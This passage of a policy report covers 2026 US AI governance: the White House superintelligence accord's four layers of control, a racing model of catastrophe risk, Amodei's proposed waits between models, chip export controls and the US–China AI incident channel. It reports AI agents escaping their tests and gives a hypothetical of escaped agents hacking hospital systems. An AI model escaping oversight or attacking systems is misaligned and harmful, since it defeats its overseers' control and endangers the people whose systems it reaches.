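Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

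- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

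The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and, as Gan points out, does not require companies to publish their audit results. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but companies had a mixed record of keeping their 2023 voluntary promises to Biden's White House. The text says it may later make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering this.

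#### Does the accord depart from the dominance policy?

The accord changes what the administration admits about AI risk much more than what it requires of companies. In New Delhi that February, Trump's science adviser had attacked "risk-focused obsessions". In September the president signed a text that treats misaligned models and unintended hacking as problems that need outside auditors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the administration's newer signals with the hands-off approach of its 2025 action plan.

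The White House's accord with AI companies creates no legal duty and does not address the pace of AI development, so it barely constrains the dominance policy. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump backed more data centres the same day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

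The administration followed up in early October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had 120 days to finish its work, or until about mid-February 2027.

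Trump published the accord, so it could also be more useful abroad than the secret testing framework that officials finished in August. Another government could ask its own developers for the same four layers, although it could not cite an American law that requires them.

#### Gan's estimate of its effect

Gan's conclusion that the accord would not slow the race follows almost directly from how the model works. In the model, a company speeds up to improve its chance of winning the prize, and the accord changes neither the prize nor the share of computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable.

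The audits could still lower the danger by making companies do more safety work. But when every company in the model uses 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because the companies also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the model allows. If they did the same safety work under a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

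Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. A rise of a quarter in productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63% if the companies kept to their old pace. But they would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%.

Gan says the model cannot be used to judge how well audits and board oversight work. That is a large omission, because the accord's most likely benefit is that an auditor finds a weak test environment before an agent escapes it. The model supports the narrower conclusion that better checks do not remove a company's reason to hurry.

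### Amodei's proposals for law

Amodei told reporters at the signing that the accord was only "a start". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out what he thought Congress should add. He had already complained about slow government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

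| | White House accord | Amodei's November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Law for frontier developers |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Outside testing, and evaluators inside each company |
| Government's power | None | Could block risky training |
| Speed | No limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |

Amodei suggests that the wait might last 60 to 90 days. He opposes a general pause. This restriction is much narrower, because a company could still finish a new model and would only have to wait before using it to develop the next one. It targets the feedback that worries him most, in which each model speeds up work on its successor.

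Gan did not model such waits, but judging by the model, their timing would matter a great deal. In Gan's 18-month race, the second half of the progress happens in roughly the last three months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes from that half. A wait of 60 to 90 days during that period would extend it from about three months to five or six.

A short wait early in the process would probably achieve less, because the companies' computing power doubles every six months in the model and a company that holds back resumes work with more chips. For example, if companies halve the share they devote to capability research, they take 22 months instead of 18. Gan also calculated that the best common rule that delays the companies by no more than a year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, which leaves most of the danger in place.

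The proposals have little support in the White House, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Congress elected in November may be more supportive. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says members of the new Congress want strict AI rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of both houses to override. Londono expects this to favour a lighter law that Trump could sign.

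### Who would gain from a slower pace?

Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some basis, because Amodei is proposing rules that his own company could meet more easily than a new one. Large companies can also spread the cost of testing and evaluators over far more revenue.

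However, a power to block risky training would apply to Anthropic too, and the proposals cover frontier developers, not every small company that uses AI. Sacks also welcomed the accord, saying on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Outside auditors and board committees also cost small developers money, so he seems to object mainly to legal requirements.

Gan's model gives a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing companies, compared with 75% for three and 81% for four or five. A rule that kept new companies out might therefore reduce the danger, even if its supporters wanted it for selfish reasons. But the model doesn't include prices or what customers lose when there are fewer competitors, so it can't show that such a rule would be worthwhile.

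Meta was the most prominent American holdout. Roytburg cites Zuckerberg's NBC News interview in the week of the Security Council session as a sign that the technology industry was not united behind Amodei and Altman. Zuckerberg signed the accord a few days later and spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence. He could do both without accepting the case for slowing down, because the accord does not limit speed.

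Supporters of open models worry about a few companies and countries controlling AI, which Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Gan's model provides some unexpected support for their position. In the model, if every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

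In practice, companies usually release open models after a delay and keep some research private, so they can still gain a lead. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who would have access to published findings. Such openness would slow a race among American companies only if their foreign rivals did not use the findings to overtake them.

### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported their claim that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. The subscribers will need to show more than similar statements, because courts generally require evidence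 that competitors agreed.

The executives disagreed about how much of an obstacle the law was. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and he acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

Both could be right about different kinds of agreement. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. A shared method for testing models could fit that description. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier, because customers lose something they would have paid for. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise concerns. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026),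 most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A law would largely avoid the problem, because companies can obey the same statute without having to agree with one another. The dominance policy therefore makes it harder to slow down, even for companies that want to. Without a federal rule, they must either slow down alone, which Gan's model suggests would achieve little, or negotiate with their competitors, which may get them sued.

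### Would China catch up?

In response to fears about China, Amodei argues that a coordinated plan could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. But the coordination he proposes among democracies would not bind Chinese companies, and the lead is small. The Asia Society put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about two or three months, roughly as long as a single wait under his November proposal.

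That comparison somewhat overstates the risk. During the wait, an American company could keep selling the new model and improving it in other ways. Chinese developers also learn from what American companies release, so slower progress at the frontier would probably slow them too. In the racing model, a leader can use part of its lead for safety without being overtaken, provided its rival does not fear defeat too much.

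Several pauses in a row would be harder to defend on these grounds. If Chinese developers could automate their own research without following American models, they might catch up after one or two pauses and have no duty to stop. How soon they could do that depends heavily on how many advanced chips they can get.

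## Chip controls and the Trump–Xi talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States asked China to cooperate on AI safety while limiting the computing power that Chinese companies could buy or rent. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect. The two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI and to open an incident channel for warning each other about dangerous AI events.

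### Chip controls since 2022

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones and has them made in Taiwan. American law also covers foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, so the US government can restrict sales to China by companies in almost any country.

Biden's Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China chips with the same calculating power but slower connections. A year later officials stopped considering connection speed, so these chips needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has plenty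 of fast memory, so it is good at running trained models. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department published limits on chip sales to most other countries, partly to keep the chips from reaching China.

Trump tightened some controls in 2025 and loosened others. In April his officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In May they dropped Biden's worldwide limits before companies had to comply. They let H20 sales resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 in return for 25%. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in the export rules. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that regulations from January 2026 require sellers to pay the government a share of their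 revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing.

The reversals fit the commercial side of the dominance policy better than the idea of a race that one country will win outright, because a government in such a race would not sell its rival powerful chips for a commission. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". By this reasoning, a Chinese company that trains on Nvidia chips is a customer with less reason to help build a Chinese alternative.

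China also had a way to limit American controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. China answered on 9 October with broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and suspended both measures for a year, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

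#### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026 the controls mostly covered the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. A new Commerce Department rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department announced the restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence.

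The timing may have had more to do with domestic events than with pressuring Xi, though it looks like the latter. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. After the scandal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had openly disagreed with Lutnick about chip restrictions, though he later played this down.

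As of 3 December, members of Congress were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A House committee had already approved the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

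Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company but money was not. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia chips.

The new rule could cause longer delays. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. With yearly releases, its latest model would be six months old on average, instead of three. Those three extra months roughly equal the current gap between the best American and Chinese models, by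 the Asia Society's estimate. But officials may grant some licences, and Moonshot may find other chips.

Some companies have also obtained banned chips through smugglers. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

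Legal sales could have been much larger than smuggling. During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, and Fudan University puts the limit at 75,000 chips for each buyer. Together they could have bought about 750,000 chips, more than five times CNAS's middle estimate for smuggling. Nvidia had delivered none of these chips by late May, and in November Bessent still spoke of "a paucity of orders".

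The two sides blame each other for the missing orders. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University says that the American conditions deterred buyers. Sending chips through American testing raised fears of tampering, and paying Washington a share of each sale would have meant accepting its authority over China's supplies. Both explanations are plausible, and they support each other, because a government that wants its own chip industry will be quicker to refuse humiliating terms.

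China's own chip industry has grown in the meantime. Chinese AI chips made up more than 41% of shipments in the country in 2025, according to Fudan University, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on several of them. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators agree further controls would only push companies towards self-sufficiency. That ambition predates the controls, since Beijing set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014. The 41% share is also weak evidence of quality, because a Chinese supplier's share rises when Nvidia's sales fall, even if its chips are no better. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

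Chinese models are close behind American ones. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Fudan University, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March on Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. The gap is weak evidence that the controls failed, because Chinese developers were still using Nvidia chips, some of them abroad, and might have pulled ahead with more. They may also have saved computing power by training on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House accused groups, most of them Chinese, of doing this in "industrial-scale campaigns".

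The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months and strengthened Beijing's case for an independent chip industry. In the racing model, that delay would let American developers be more careful, unless the controls also made Chinese developers more afraid of losing.

### Beijing, May 2026

American and Chinese officials had held only one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. Biden's officials did not hold a second round in their remaining eight months, and Fudan University says it dropped off the agenda after Trump took office. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how many incidents frontier systems were causing.

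Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two governments' main written accounts do not mention AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists a new Board of Trade and purchases of aircraft and farm goods. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) covers Taiwan, trade and the wars in Iran and Ukraine. China first officially confirmed plans for AI talks on 19 May, when a spokesman said at a press briefing that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

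American officials said much more in interviews. Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", but neither he nor Bessent explained what a guardrail would require.

Bessent's protocol was modest because it concerned criminals and terrorists and would not limit what either government or its own developers did. But he also described a broader ambition, telling Reuters that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". This repeats the dominance policy's claim about standards, and the United States still has no federal safety rules to serve as an example.

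Trump and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, gave conflicting accounts of whether the presidents had discussed chips. Greer said chip controls were "not a major topic". Trump first said the subject "didn't come up", then that it "did come up". The Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that this left AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that neither side announced new export controls. That suited China, which was trying to forestall them, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026).

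### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The officials discussed AI as part of a round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

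Xi's visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the most substantial written agreement on AI of the three meetings. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the agreement in three sentences. The two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but listed it separately from AI.

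CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, and that the White House, in its own statement, also announced an agreement to use Trump's term "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows that each government wrote its own version of even a short, friendly agreement.

The presidents' public statements were further apart. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). This was partly a complaint about chip controls, the main way the United States guards against Chinese AI. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is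 the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He gave his "globalist scheme" speech at the UN two days before the talks.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave more details of the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before developers deploy them and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The US government has experience of such assessments through CAISI's voluntary tests.

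Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen nine days later, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. In the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi addressed AI safety in one sentence, calling for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account also lists "super intelligence", along with farm goods and energy, among the areas where Trump wanted more cooperation. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their relationship. The account does not mention the incident channel, military uses of AI or the exchange due that month.

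Trump said afterwards that the two countries had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails", but again gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that he also used the talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation.

| Item | In writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
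| AI dialogue | Both governments, September | China's spokesman confirmed the plan on 19 May |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September | Bessent described its purpose on 10 November |
| Guardrails | No published terms | Trump and Bessent in May, Trump again in November |
| Humans in military decisions | No statement after the talks | Bessent on 20 November |

#### The reported agreement on military decisions

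The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

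The first version would rule out drones that pick their own targets, while the last would let a general order an attack and leave every later decision to the drones. Neither side has said which version Xi accepted, if he accepted any. The weakest version is the most likely, because American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons the day after Bessent spoke.

An agreement that only one side reports calls for some caution. After the Beijing summit, the White House said the presidents had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out that Chinese statements did not affirm this. Xi's general call for human control of AI is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

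Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that statement in its account of the meeting, and Fudan University also describes it as a position both presidents affirmed. It had no verification, and it required little of either country because neither is known to have planned to hand that decision to a machine. But its scope is clear. The Shenzhen agreement, if it exists, would be much broader, and officers in both countries would need to know what counts as "major" to apply it.

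### How the incident channel would work

The channel is meant to stop either government from misreading an accident in the other country. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and began breaking into Chinese hospital computers. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers and suspect the US government. American officials could use the channel to say it was an accident, describe how the agents were getting in and help Chinese engineers shut them out. Chinese officials could likewise warn the United States if a Chinese company's agents attacked American hospitals.

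Bessent said the aim was for the two sides to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, in remarks quoted by Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("US Treasury Secretary: The United States and China Start a New Round of AI Dialogue"). Like the Cold War hotline, the channel would not limit any technology or require inspections, which is probably why it went from an American proposal to a written agreement in less than a week.

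The governments have not publicly settled most of the working details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also have not published a definition of an incident, so it is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company.

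A trigger would also have to specify how early to give a warning. If officials wait until they understand an incident, fast-moving AI agents may already have crossed the border. If they report every suspicious test, the other side will learn a great deal about unreleased models and may start ignoring the alerts. A warning can also help a rival's hackers if it describes the flaw that an agent exploited.

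Verification is harder still, because neither government can check that the other reports everything. Each would be most tempted to stay silent about an accident in a secret military project. Either could also use a false alert as cover for a deliberate attack. The channel can still be useful without verification, since the country under attack would often see the damage itself and mainly need an explanation. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

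Another problem, which US policy helps to maintain, is that Washington may not learn of an AI incident in time to warn Beijing. No federal law requires developers to report incidents, and the state laws allow them between 72 hours and 15 days, which is too slow for an emergency. OpenAI might well call the White House immediately after a dangerous accident, but it would be doing so voluntarily. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, in some cases within an hour, though that rule was not written for AI that escapes human control.

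This is one of the clearest cases of a missing domestic rule weakening an international agreement that the administration itself wanted. The incident reports proposed in the FRONTIER Act would help.

### Did race framing prevent a stronger agreement?

Talk of a race may have kept the two governments from agreeing on anything demanding. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they have "professed the value of AI for global competition". The limited agenda supports this. Bessent's proposals dealt with criminals and accidents, but not with how fast either country develops AI or what its government does with it. Even after Shenzhen, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

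The other reading is that competition led the two sides to talk. Bessent said before the Beijing meeting that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said instead that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing. Each side can therefore attribute the talks to its own strength, which may have made it easier for both to take part.

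The US–China AI talks have not followed changes in the chip controls as closely as they should have if the controls were forcing China to negotiate or stopping it from doing so. The 2024 talks took place under strict controls. In 2025 Trump loosened some of them, and there were no AI talks. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to talk while Washington was approving H200 sales. In September they agreed on the channel without discussing chips, and in November Xi asked for more coordination the same day the new rule took effect.

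Alarm about the technology better explains why the talks resumed, and neither government had to give up competing to address it. Before the Beijing summit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", and regulators and banks feared that criminals would use such models for cyberattacks. By September, AI agents from several American companies had escaped from their tests. According to Fudan University, Reuters reported in May that Trump's diplomatic advisers wanted communication channels to avoid accidental conflict.

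Framing AI as a race probably made the agreement narrower, but a much stronger one was unlikely anyway. Biden's officials, who talked less about dominance, got one meeting and one sentence on nuclear weapons. They had also begun the chip controls, so softer language from Washington would not have removed China's main grievance. Any limit on training or military use would have needed inspections that neither government has shown much sign of accepting.

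The two governments could define an incident and name the officials who would take the call without allowing inspections or giving up their positions in the race. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip controls to test relations. If the two governments still publish working rules for the channel, that would be good evidence that they can keep safety talks separate from the chip dispute.
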